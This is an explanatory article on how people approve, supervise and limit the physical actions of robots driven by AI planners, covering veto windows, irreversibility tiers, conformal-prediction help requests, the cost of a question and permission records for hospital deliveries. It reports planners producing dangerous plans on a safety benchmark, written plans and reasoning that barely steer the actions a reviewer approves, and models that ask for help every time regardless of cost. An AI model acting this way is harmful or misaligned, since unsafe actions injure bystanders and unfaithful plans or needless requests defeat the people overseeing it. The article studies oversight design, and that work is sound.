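# Human approval and oversight of physical actions taken by embodied AI agents

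## What does it mean for a person to approve a robot's action?

An embodied AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out through a physical machine, such as a robot arm, car, drone or humanoid. One way to control such a machine is human approval, in which a person reviews what it proposes to do before it acts and decides whether it may go ahead. Designers of aircraft and undersea equipment have used versions of this idea for decades. It matters more now because robots have begun to decide for themselves what to do. Most of the roughly five million industrial robots in use still repeat a single task, according to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026), but humanoid shipments are projected to grow from about 2,500 in 2024 to 82,000 in 2026.

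The planner, often a language model, is the part of the agent that turns a goal into a sequence of actions. When a person approves what the planner proposes, they create a permission, which is a recorded authority with a scope and an expiry. The scope defines which robot may do what, to which objects, in which places and under what limits and conditions. The expiry is the time, event or number of uses after which the permission no longer holds, and revoking a permission means withdrawing it before then. An approval gate is software or hardware outside the planner that blocks any action without a valid permission. A runtime monitor compares what the robot is doing with what the permission covers. A material change is a change in the plan or the surroundings large enough that the earlier approval no longer covers the action.

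All of this assumes that there is some definite thing to approve. With a robot it takes some work to say what that is.

### From instruction to motion

*Introducing Helix 02*, the humanoid maker Figure's account of its own control software, describes a robot that unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen in four minutes. An instruction sets the goal. To reach it, the robot needs a plan (an ordered series of steps), a trajectory for each step (the path its joints follow over time), and motor commands (the signals that drive each joint). In Figure's robot, one layer of software interprets the scene and the language, a second sets target positions for every joint 200 times a second, and a third sends motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot upright.

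| Level | In the kitchen | Pace | What a person could approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Unload the dishwasher" | Once per task | Whether the robot does this job at all, and when |
| Plan | Open the door, take out the bowls, stack them | Once, plus any revisions | The order, the objects, anything missing |
| Step | "Carry the bowls to the counter" | About every 4 seconds | This action on this object |
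| Trajectory | Path of arms, legs and torso | 200 targets a second | A path drawn on a screen; limits on speed and reach |
| Motor command | Signal to each joint | 1,000 a second | Only general limits, such as maximum force |

Figure counts 61 actions in the four minutes. In that time, the second layer issues about 48,000 sets of joint targets and the third about 240,000 sets of motor commands. Nobody can approve those targets and commands one by one. Slowing them down wouldn't help much, because the right command for the left knee depends on every other joint and on where the robot's weight is at that millisecond.

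A person can approve a robot's actions one step at a time, but this is slow. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, ran a two-armed robot whose planner took about 1.1 seconds to produce each short plan, and the arms spent 71% of the running time waiting. A person would usually need longer than 1.1 seconds to read each plan. Mistakes are still a reason to check, since Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes. But spending five seconds on each of those movements would take a person almost fourteen hours. The workable arrangement is for a person to approve a goal, a plan or a few consequential steps, and to set limits on the robot's lower-level actions.

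### Is there a plan to read?

How much of a planned action a person can see depends on the agent's design. In some agents, a language model plans by calling named skills, which are programs or trained routines such as "grasp" or "go to", with the object or place filled in. The plan is written as text before the robot moves, so a person can delete a line from it. An approval gate can also hold each call until it has permission.

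Vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and an instruction directly into movement. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, describes three patterns. Monolithic models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA use one network from image to action, usually with no readable step in between. Dual systems pair a slow vision-language model with a fast action module, and the two are connected by latent features, which are numbers rather than words. Figure's robot works in a similar way. Its top layer can handle a sentence like "Carry the bowls to the counter", but it passes latents to the layer below, and Figure mentions no written list of the 61 actions that a person could have approved beforehand. Hierarchical models produce something readable, such as a subtask in words, a path drawn over the camera image or a picture of the intended result. These categories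 overlap, since the single-network model π0.5 also writes a subtask in text before it acts. Even readable plans can come too fast for a person to approve, as with the planner in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026), which runs about twice a second.

One could show people the movement itself before they approve it. Most recent VLAs for handling objects predict a chunk of future actions at once. For NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a chunk is 16 actions, which lasts about 0.13 seconds at 120 actions a second. A longer chunk would make a better preview, but the robot may not execute all of it. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) distinguishes the number of actions a model predicts from the number the robot executes before the model replans. If the robot executes fewer actions than the model predicted, the rest of the previewed motion is replaced with motion nobody has seen.

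A worse problem is that a readable plan may have little to do with what the robot does. Xie and colleagues tested this on a hierarchical system they adapted from π0.5 for the experiment. Its planner writes waypoints, each giving a target arm position, a gripper setting and a duration. They held the images, the instruction and the model's random noise fixed, and erased each target by replacing it with the arm's starting position. This changed the robot's actions only 0.6% as much as redrawing the noise did, and task success hardly changed. The action module also received the images and the instruction, and had learned to rely almost entirely on those. A person who approved the waypoints would have approved something that had almost no influence on where the arm went.

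That is only one system, and the fault looks fixable. After the researchers fed the target directly into every layer of the action module and trained against shortcuts, erasing the target cut success by 7.4 percentage points on a set of long simulated tasks. But written reasoning seems to have a similar weakness. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves a robot's performance from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action, and a model can have the first without the second. In tests of driving models, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) found that removing the written reasoning changed the planned motion only slightly, while corrupting it into nonsense had a moderate effect.

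Execution can also go wrong when the plan is right. *RoboThink* (2026) describes a robot that plans the correct motion towards some orange juice, but a small unknown drift on every command pushes its hand away. The runtime monitor has to catch this error, because the person has already approved the plan by then.

### Before, during and after

Strictly speaking, a person approves an action before the robot takes it. Under supervision, the robot acts without prior approval while a person watches and can interrupt. In a takeover, the person steers the robot directly instead of judging its actions. In remote assistance, a distant person gives advice or confirms a choice, but the robot still controls its own motion. In a review, someone examines the record after the action, repairs what they can, and may restrict what the robot is allowed to do next time.

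Policy documents tend to describe human involvement in terms of a loop. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, a human is "in the loop" if the system cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation, and "on the loop" if it can normally work alone. Robot vacuum cleaners are among its examples of "out of the loop" systems. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) classifies agents by the person's role instead. An "operator" does the high-level planning and delegates parts of the work to the agent, while the agent contacts an "approver" only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs a sign-off. The paper leaves open the question of how to prevent "meaningless approvals".

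A well-known problem with supervision is that it can give operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", which is how the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs.

Where it works, correcting an action afterwards is attractive because it spares people interruptions. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) compared three versions of a medication aid, one that required confirmation, one that recorded the dose automatically and offered an undo, and one that was fully automatic. The undo reverses a log entry, but it could not have reversed handing over the pill if the machine had done that too.

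### Waiting for a yes, or for the absence of a no

A person can approve a robot's action in advance either by explicitly agreeing to it or by not vetoing it in time. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described both forms in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and manipulators. Their ten levels of automation range from full human control to a computer that acts entirely on its own. At level five, the computer carries out the action it has selected only if the human approves, while at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto the action and proceeds if there is no veto.

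Aviation researchers call the first arrangement management by consent and the second, where people step in only for unusual cases, management by exception. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) studied consent with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods looked at proposals to give aircraft more freedom over their flight paths and leave air traffic controllers to manage the exceptions.

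At level five of the scale, the robot acts only if the person consents, while at level six it acts unless the person vetoes the plan in time. If the approver doesn't respond because they have left the room, lost the connection or misread the message, the robot stays where it is at level five but moves at level six. The records differ too, because after a veto window closes, the log looks the same whether the person considered the plan and allowed it or never saw it.

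*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting", arguing that a single line from human control to automation can represent only cases in which more of one means less of the other. It proposes measuring the two separately, so that a system can score high on both. The argument is fairly persuasive for robots, because a humanoid can adjust its own balance 1,000 times a second while a person decides which objects it may touch.

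Software agents already mix methods in this way. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Fifteen ask people to approve individual operations and 16 let them set boundaries, such as permitted folders, so at least ten do both. They argue that no user can list in advance every permission an agent will need, because new sub-goals turn up during the work. A robot in a kitchen raises the same problem, made harder because other people move the bowls while it works.

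### Safe, authorized, consented to

A person's "yes" may be an answer to any of three questions, and people easily mistake one for another.

Is the action safe? Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the example of a warehouse robot on its way to a pallet. The distance it needs to stop is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + d_{\text{margin}}$$

where $v$ is speed, $\tau$ the delay between sensing and reacting, $a$ the braking deceleration and $d_{\text{margin}}$ a safety margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres. If something blocks its view and it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the motion is unsafe, however sensible the errand. A supervisor's approval does nothing to the braking distance.

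A person's approval authorizes a robot's action only if that person has the right to give it. Rachman and colleagues open with an imagined care home in 2036, where a resident asks a robot for water to take with some pills. Suppose the resident asks for the pills too. The robot can carry a pill box without hurting anyone, but if the home lets only nurses give out medicine, neither the resident nor a visitor can authorize the robot to bring it. The same question arises with delegation, in which one agent passes part of its task and permission to another. A nurse's permission for one robot may not extend to a second.

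Have the people it affects consented? In the same scenario a resident asks for a bath. Turn that around, so that a nurse with full authority orders the bath, the water is the right temperature, and the resident does not want it. The action is then safe and authorized, and the robot still should not do it. (Management by consent, confusingly, concerns the operator's agreement and not the resident's.)

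"Authorization" can also have a broader meaning, the verdict after seven checks. These cover the meaning of the request, the reliability of the robot's picture of the world, physical feasibility, timing, site rules, the fallback and the audit record. The action goes ahead only if all seven pass. This usefully guards against accepting a model's proposal just because it seems confident and plausible, but none of the checks specifically covers the consent of the person in the bath.

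### What changes when the action is physical

Some effects of a physical action, such as a scald or a broken hip, can't be reversed the way a deleted file can be restored from a backup. Approval beforehand therefore matters more for physical actions than for digital ones, and review afterward matters less.

The scene can also change while the person decides. If Or's warehouse robot kept rolling while a person took three seconds to decide, it would cover 3.6 metres before it began to brake. If it waits instead, someone may step into the aisle before the approval arrives, and the approval will be based on an outdated view of the scene.

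Stopping a robot can also do harm. A humanoid stays upright only because its software keeps correcting its balance, so cutting the power may drop it on someone nearby. A robot that freezes while lifting a resident out of the bath makes things worse. The robot needs a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm, and this may differ from stopping. Refusing the lift before it begins does little harm, but halfway through, the robot may have to set the resident down before it can stop. Whoever approves the lift is therefore committing to that step too.

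## Which physical actions should wait for a person?

The simplest rule, asking a person to approve every action, can work for a robot that does one slow, important thing a day, but not for one that makes thousands of movements. People also stop reading requests that come too often, and Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, warns that they get used to them and approve them automatically. Designers have therefore looked for rules that let most actions proceed without approval. A robot might ask only before irreversible actions, only in certain places or near certain people, or only when it is unsure what to do.

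### Irreversible actions

There is a decent argument that robots should ask a person before taking irreversible actions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a theoretical paper about robots designed to preserve people's ability to reach their own goals, points out that a person may have given a command by mistake. If the result is permanent, the person also can't change their mind once the robot has obeyed, so asking first gives them a little more time to reconsider.

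Two published scales try to sort actions this way. Helixar AI's HDP-P package, according to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, checks a robot's commands before they reach its motors and sorts them into four classes. Haklidir's CoRVE, a framework that is so far only a design, scores each action's irreversibility from 0 to 1 and splits the scores into three tiers.

| Scale | Level | Examples | Does the robot ask? |
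|---|---|---|---|
| HDP-P | Class 0: reversible | Reading a sensor | No |
| HDP-P | Class 1: reversible with effort | Ordinary pick-and-place | No |
| HDP-P | Class 2: normally irreversible | Press-fitting a part, gluing | Yes |
| HDP-P | Class 3: irreversible and harmful | Crushing something, overriding safety limits | No, the action is prohibited |
| CoRVE | Tier 1: below 0.3 | Moving a cup, opening a door | Depends on a wider risk score |
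| CoRVE | Tier 2: 0.3 to 0.7 | Giving non-critical medication, rearranging furniture | Depends on a wider risk score |
| CoRVE | Tier 3: 0.7 and above | Surgical incision, discarding items, touching a vulnerable person | Always |

The HDP-P answers come from the package's sample settings, which also cap the robot at class 1. A class 2 action therefore seems to need a higher cap as well as a confirmation.

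The two scales give different answers about throwing away food. Under HDP-P, a robot that drops a tub of leftovers in the bin is doing ordinary pick-and-place, so it could probably go ahead. Under CoRVE, it is discarding an item, so it has to ask. CoRVE gives the better answer in Haklidir's example, where a resident has said only "keep the house tidy" and the household's robots decide between them to throw out expired items. But a cooking robot that followed the same rule would ask about every eggshell. HDP-P would let it bin the eggshell, but also a wedding ring that someone had left in a saucer. The level also changes with time, since the owner can get the ring back until someone empties the bin.

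Touching a frail person is a harder case. CoRVE puts all physical contact with a vulnerable person in tier 3, although most touches leave no lasting effect. The reasons are presumably that a clumsy touch can break a bone and that people have a right to decide who touches them. Those are good reasons to ask, but they concern harm and consent rather than reversibility. Taken literally, the rule would also require a robot to ask an unsteady resident for fresh consent before catching them mid-fall. HDP-P's classes don't mention people, and its sample force limit of 45 newtons, about the weight of a 4.6-kilogram object, is the same for a bruised arm as for a cardboard box.

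Some of the published examples are awkward too. Haklidir gives oral medication a score of 0.6, which is tier 2, but elsewhere the paper uses administered medication as an example of something that can't be recovered. HDP-P puts press-fitting in class 2, yet a factory robot may do it thousands of times a shift, and a bad fit means scrapping one part. Irreversibility means a mistake can't be repaired, but it doesn't measure how bad or how likely the mistake would be.

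### Places and people

Rules about place are easier to enforce because a robot can usually determine its location. HDP-P's settings include a list of excluded zones, and an approval gate can compare a command's target with that list without interpreting the task. However, the danger often moves, which makes rules about place less reliable.

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) give a robot the instruction "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." Putting the knife on the table or in a closed drawer would satisfy the instruction, but only the drawer keeps it from the child. If no child were nearby, the table would be fine. In another example, a robot makes a delivery in the middle of a church service. The same delivery to the same building an hour later would bother nobody.

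A useful rule of this kind has to mention people and circumstances as well as coordinates, for example "ask before leaving anything sharp within a child's reach". That rule works only if the robot detects the child, and in a house with a toddler, the robot may end up asking almost every time it puts down something sharp.

### When the robot is unsure

The robot can also ask when it doesn't know which action the person wants. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) started most of the current work on this with a system called KnowNo. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one.

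Suppose someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, the software adds a fifth option ("an option not listed here"), and the model gives each option $y$ a probability $f(y)$. The robot needs a threshold that separates plausible options from the rest.

The threshold comes from a calibration set, which is a collection of $N$ earlier situations in which a person has marked the right step. For each one, the researchers compute a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right step, so the score is high when the model was badly wrong. They choose an acceptable error rate $\epsilon$, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the score in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, which they call $\hat{q}$. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option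 with

$$f(y) \ge 1 - \hat{q}$$

If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

For example, in nine calibration examples a model might assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.35 and 0.12 to the right step. Each example's score is one minus that probability. For a target of 80%, the cutoff is the eighth-smallest score, since $\lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$. That score is 0.65, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.35. If the plastic bowl gets 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.40, both remain and the robot asks which one to use. If the person had mentioned plastic, the model might give 0.80 and 0.15, and the robot would go ahead without asking. Raising the target to 90% lowers the threshold to 0.12, so the robot would ask in that case too.

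The method guarantees that the set $C$ contains the right step $y^*$ with at least the chosen probability:

$$P(y^* \in C) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

This works because the new situation is assumed to be exchangeable with the nine old ones, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally probable. Its score is therefore equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, and the right step passes the threshold in eight of them. The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate, but a worse model leaves more options in the set, so the robot asks for help more often.

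A robot with this guarantee can still be consistently wrong about one kind of object. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review, notes that the guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average across situations. A robot could meet a 90% target by being right about every cup and wrong about every medicine bottle, if bottles made up less than a tenth of its work. The guarantee of task success also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the step it chose.

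Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, aiming for it to pick the right step 85% of the time. It did so 87% of the time, compared with 62% when it could not ask for help. But it completed the task only 76% of the time, because choosing the right object doesn't guarantee a successful grasp. It asked for help in 67% of trials, and in a longer food-sorting task it asked at least once in 92% of them. An uncertainty rule can still avoid unnecessary questions about some rubbish. In one of the kitchen requests, a person mentions an apple and bottled water, says "it is rotten", and asks the robot to dispose of it. Only the apple can rot, so a good planner needs no help, while CoRVE would ask because the robot is discarding something.

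Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions and to deal with failed movements. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small language model to leave fewer options in the set. The model moved an agent around a simulated grid, choosing among six actions. Before training, it was so confident in wrong actions that the method kept all six and asked at every step. At a 95% target, ordinary training cut this to 12.7% of steps, and training that also penalized extra options cut it to 9.7%. About half the missions still needed at least one question. At an 85% target, the same model asked at only 1% of steps.

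*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses movements the robot can't perform. The system samples ten possible movements from the robot's controller, predicts the result of each with a learned simulator, and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then narrows down a list of these descriptions plus "none of the above". If several options remain, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to steer the arm. In a cup-sorting task, people had to supply 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when they watched and stepped in as they saw fit, and 16% when the robot asked for help because several trained copies of its controller disagreed.

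Exchangeability is much harder to count on outside a laboratory. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of a two-armed robot, notes that data from a working robot are correlated over time and drift as hardware wears and surroundings change. The effect of such changes seems to vary widely. The trained grid planner kept the right actions in its sets for 98.1% of missions in a new layout with new objects, above its 95% target. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) applied the same method to kidney disease with a 90% target. Coverage was 80% to 98% on patients from the original dataset but 21% to 25% on patients from another. When a robot moves from a test kitchen to a real one, it is hard to predict which of these results it will resemble.

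### What a question is worth

None of these rules weighs the cost of a question against the harm it might prevent. The calculation is short. Let $p$ be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, $H$ the harm avoided by stopping a wrong action, $d$ the chance that the reviewer notices it is wrong, and $c$ the cost of asking. If the robot acts without asking, the expected loss is $pH$. If it asks, the expected loss is $c + p(1-d)H$, because the reviewer misses some wrong actions. Asking is better when

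$$p \times d \times H > c$$

$H$ is higher when an action can't be undone or when children are nearby, and $p$ is higher when the agent is unsure about the instruction, so each of the earlier rules covers one part of this calculation.

A robot clearing out a fridge might ask a person before throwing an item away. Each question takes half a minute of the person's time, worth about €0.20, and there is a 2% chance that the owner wants to keep the item. The table gives the expected saving from a question, $pdH$, for a reviewer who notices 80% of mistakes and one who notices 40%.

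| Item | Harm if wrongly thrown out | Reviewer notices 80% | Reviewer notices 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftovers | €6 | €0.10: don't ask | €0.05: don't ask |
| Birthday cake | €20 | €0.32: ask | €0.16: don't ask |
| Insulin | €300 | €4.80: ask | €2.40: ask |

The mechanical action is the same in all three rows. For the cake, the better reviewer is worth asking but the worse one isn't. Reviewers can also reject good actions. If they do this 5% of the time and each wrong refusal costs €2 in hassle, each question costs about €0.10 more, and even the better reviewer is barely worth asking about the cake.

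A poor reviewer makes a question less valuable without making the action any safer. Suppose a robot lifting a resident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an injury that counts as €100,000 of harm, an expected loss of €100 per lift. Suppose also that a human carer could do the lift for €40. A reviewer who notices 80% of bad lifts reduces the expected loss to €20, so using the robot makes sense. With one who notices 10%, it is still €90. The question is still worth €0.20, but the robot shouldn't be doing the lift at all. (Putting a price on a broken hip is uncomfortable, but any rule about when to ask does it implicitly.)

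Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, work out a related rule for a simulated robot that has failed at a task and must choose a repair. The right repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one costs 11 including the repair that follows, and a question costs 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability $a$, then

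$$\text{cost of acting} = 11 - 10a, \qquad \text{cost of asking} = 6 - 1.5a$$

and the robot should ask whenever $a$ is below 0.588. The threshold rises to 0.82 if a question costs 1 and falls to 0.24 if it costs 6. At a cost of 10, the robot should never ask.

The threshold also depends on how good the person's answers are. For a second person, who names the true cause 50% of the time and is unhelpful 45% of the time, the threshold falls to about 0.36, so a robot that is right 40% of the time should ask the first person but not the second.

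Sometimes a sensor is a better source of information than a person. When the simulated robot dropped an object, classifiers using camera images identified the cause at most 55% of the time, while a classifier using the robot's force sensors did so 99% of the time. Reading a sensor also usually takes less effort than interrupting someone.

A robot can also learn when asking for help is likely to be useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much a person's help would add. Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot exploring an outdoor area, while also checking the objects it had detected. The robot raised 17.0 alerts per ten-minute session under a fixed rule, which triggered an alert when it got stuck or stopped covering new ground, and 10.7 under the learned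 rule. With the learned rule, it also explored 678 square metres instead of 596, and people rated their workload lower. They rated it highest when there were no alerts, perhaps because they had to keep watching the robot themselves.

These were requests for help rather than approval, and a mistake mostly wasted time. That makes it acceptable for a robot to get stuck a few hundred times while it learns, but a care home can't let a robot learn by dropping residents.

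### Should the planner decide?

The simplest arrangement would be to let the planner avoid dangerous actions itself and ask a person when it detects a problem. Zhang and colleagues tested whether planners avoid dangerous actions using DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks. Each task describes the scene, the goal and the available actions in a formal language. The description includes facts such as a child being near the table, but doesn't identify which actions are dangerous. Software then checks whether the plan reaches the goal and whether any step triggers a danger condition hidden from the planner, so the scoring doesn't rely on another model's judgment.

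In a test of 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks, five models completed more than 90% of the tasks, but only 48% to 81% of their completed plans were safe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4% of tasks but produced a dangerous one on about 28%. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, did best, but nearly one in five of its working plans was still dangerous.

Models that were better at planning weren't much better at noticing danger. Among the 18 open models, each tenfold increase in size added about 27 percentage points to the share of tasks completed, but only 4.5 points to the share of plans that avoided danger, whether or not those plans would have worked. Models had particular trouble with privacy and social norms. Three proprietary reasoning models did much better than the rest, which suggests training can improve this, although it isn't clear what their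 developers did differently.

These percentages could be too low or too high for everyday use. The researchers chose the 1,044 tasks because they were difficult for seven reference models, so ordinary chores should go better. On a sample of the easier tasks, two large models produced safe, working plans 60% and 64% of the time. The proprietary models date from November 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But the tests were also simpler than real kitchens, which are full of irrelevant things. When the researchers added irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, the share of safe, working plans fell by 18.6 points on average.

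A planner that hasn't identified the knife as a problem won't ask about it. Even a model that detects that something has gone wrong may ask at the wrong times. Pathak and Krishna gave six open vision-language models the choice between acting and asking, and stated the penalty for asking. Three asked every time, even when the penalty was 10 and the best policy was never to ask. Llama asked only 19% to 29% of the time, even when the penalty was low. The models' stated confidence was no help. Qwen reported 50 out of 100 for every dropped object, and one of NVIDIA's Cosmos models reported 100 even when its answer was that nobody could determine the cause. These are small models, and the strongest ones might do better. Still, Pathak and Krishna seem right to recommend basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy and explicit penalties rather than on the model's own confidence. In a robot, that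 means putting the rule in the approval gate, with the planner's uncertainty as one input.

People can set a rule once instead of answering the same question every day. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose a "delegation envelope" for AI agents in general. The agent acts freely within a set of actions that someone has authorized in advance and asks about borderline cases. For anything outside the set, it either refers the matter to a person or does nothing. The more severe the possible consequences, the more confident the system must be that an action falls within the set. A care home might let a robot carry dishes, have it ask before throwing out food, and keep it from lifting residents.

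Armesto and Kolb add that a sequence of steps can be forbidden even if each step is allowed. A robot may be allowed to turn on the stove and to leave the kitchen, but it shouldn't leave right after turning on the stove.

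## What must an approval specify, and when does it expire?

When a person approves a robot's action, software has to store the approval in a form that an approval gate can check. Hospitals are a good example because robots there already carry a lot of medicine. In a company statement published by Healthcare Dive (2025), the maker of the hospital robot Moxi reports more than 300,000 pharmacy deliveries by July 2025, including narcotics and chemotherapy for children.

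The orders for such trips can be very short. Staff send out the infusion robot described in *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* by entering a destination department on its screen, and it follows a preprogrammed route. In *Nurses’ Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, where people played nurse and patient, the nurse picked a room and typed a list of items.

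An approval may need to specify only a destination if the machine follows fixed routes. An agent that plans its own route and uses a gripper could carry out the same order in many ways, some of them bad, so its approval must also set limits on how it acts.

### A permission for one delivery

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a robot that takes medicine package P1 from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The robot may use its obstacle sensors and the public corridor, but it may not enter private offices, record video, swap the package or deliver it to another station. The table expands this example into a full permission record, with an invented approver, robot and limits.

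| Field | Entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | A. Moreau, ward nurse, personal login | The gate can't tell whether this person may order medicine |
| Robot | Delivery robot 7, by hardware serial number | A robot with no locking drawer could use the permission |
| Action types | Pick up, drive, carry, unlock drawer on arrival | The robot could open the package or hand it to a patient |
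| Object | Package P1, by barcode | The right station could get somebody else's medicine |
| Route | Desk A to Station 101 by the public corridor | P1 could go to the wrong ward, or through a crowded waiting room |
| Excluded rooms | Private offices, patient rooms | A detour could take the robot past someone undressing |
| Speed and force | At most 1 m/s and 30 newtons | Only the machine's general maximum would apply |
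| Time window | 13:50 to 14:30 | P1 could arrive after the patient has had a replacement dose |
| Number of uses | One | A repeated message could start a second delivery |
| Delegation | Not allowed | Another robot could take over without anyone having agreed to it |

A completed field can also be useless. For example, if the whole ward shares one login, the record shows that login as the approver, but nobody can find out who gave the approval.

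The limits have to suit the machine. The HDP-P specification includes a sample permission for a factory arm that caps force at 50 newtons and speed at 0.25 metres per second. At that speed, a delivery robot would take 20 minutes to travel 300 metres. The infusion robot travels at 2 metres per second and could cover the distance in two and a half minutes, although a nurse might well want it to go slower past patients on crutches.

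Unlike the hospital record, the same sample permission contains a hash of the robot's control model, which is a short fingerprint computed from the model's file. If someone changes the model, the hash changes and the permission stops working. This is sensible because the person approved the robot with its earlier software, but it also means that every harmless update cancels every permission. To avoid this, *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes that a permission for a software agent include a measurement of the agent taken when the person authorized it, along with the kinds of change it may undergo without a new approval.

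The record should also avoid relying on free text, because a gate can match barcodes but has little way to check an action against an instruction like "deliver the medicine carefully". *HDP* (2026), the protocol for software agents that HDP-P extends, requires a sentence describing what the person authorized, but makes the lists of permitted tools and resources optional. It leaves each application to check actions against that sentence.

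Filling in ten fields for every box of tablets is impractical, and staff don't have to do it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) separates a mandate, which a person signs once, from approval of a particular action. The mandate contains the permitted actions, the actions that need fresh approval, the right to delegate and an expiry. Each request carries two flags, one for "within the mandate" and one for "a human approved this specific action". In the hospital, a pharmacy manager could sign a mandate for robot 7 each morning with the route, the exclusions and the limits. The nurse would add the package, the station and the deadline, and narcotics would need a fresh approval every time. Because the flags are separate, someone reading the log later can tell whether a person approved a particular delivery or only the morning's mandate.

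### When one robot passes the job to another

Haklidir's CoRVE, the framework whose top irreversibility tier always requires a question, has its own format for recording consent:

$$C = \langle H, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{S}, T, \mathcal{E}, P \rangle$$

$H$ is the person consenting, $\mathcal{A}$ the permitted actions, $\mathcal{S}$ the permitted places (which can include parts of the body), $T$ the start and end times, and $\mathcal{E}$ the exclusions. $P$ is 1 if a robot may pass the consent on and 0 otherwise. It stays at 0 unless the person changes it.

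The tuple can't serve as the hospital record because it has no entry for the robot, the object, speed and force, or the number of uses. It also identifies a different person. In Haklidir's hospital example, $H$ is the patient whom the action affects, while the approver in the hospital record is a nurse with authority over medicine. A robot needs approval from both before it gives the patient a tablet.

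Haklidir focuses mostly on what happens to consent when robots delegate to other robots. For example, a patient agrees that a nursing robot may help with "daily care". The nursing robot asks a pharmacy robot to deliver some medicine, and the pharmacy robot asks a bedside robot to give it to the patient. By then hours may have passed, and the bedside robot has an instruction to give a tablet but no access to the conversation in which the patient agreed. Each robot may have interpreted its instruction reasonably, but the patient is given a tablet after agreeing only to help with daily care.

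Haklidir calls this consent chain degradation and writes it as

$$C_i = f_i(C_{i-1}, \delta_i, \epsilon_i)$$

where $C_i$ is the consent that remains after step $i$, $f_i$ describes how that robot delegates, $\delta_i$ is the gap between what one robot meant and what the next understood, and $\epsilon_i$ covers changes in the surroundings since the person agreed. Nobody can compute this yet, and Haklidir offers it only as notation for thinking about the problem.

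The computable part is a risk score, a weighted sum of four numbers between 0 and 1 that measure the action's irreversibility, the time since consent, the length of the chain of robots, and the vagueness of what the person agreed to. Haklidir's example gives irreversibility a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. The maximum time since consent is eight hours, and the maximum chain length is five robots. If the score exceeds 0.45, the robot has to ask for consent again.

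Giving oral medication has an irreversibility of 0.6. Three hours out of eight is 0.375, three robots out of five is 0.6, and "daily care" gets 0.3 for vagueness. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives

$$0.24 + 0.075 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.495$$

so the robot asks the patient. Without the time term the total is 0.42, which leaves 0.03 before the threshold. Time adds 0.2 for every eight hours, so with everything else fixed it crosses the threshold after 72 minutes. Up to then, the bedside robot could give the tablet on the strength of the original conversation. Moving a pillow, with a shorter chain and a clearer request, scores 0.215 after three hours and only 0.34 after the full eight.

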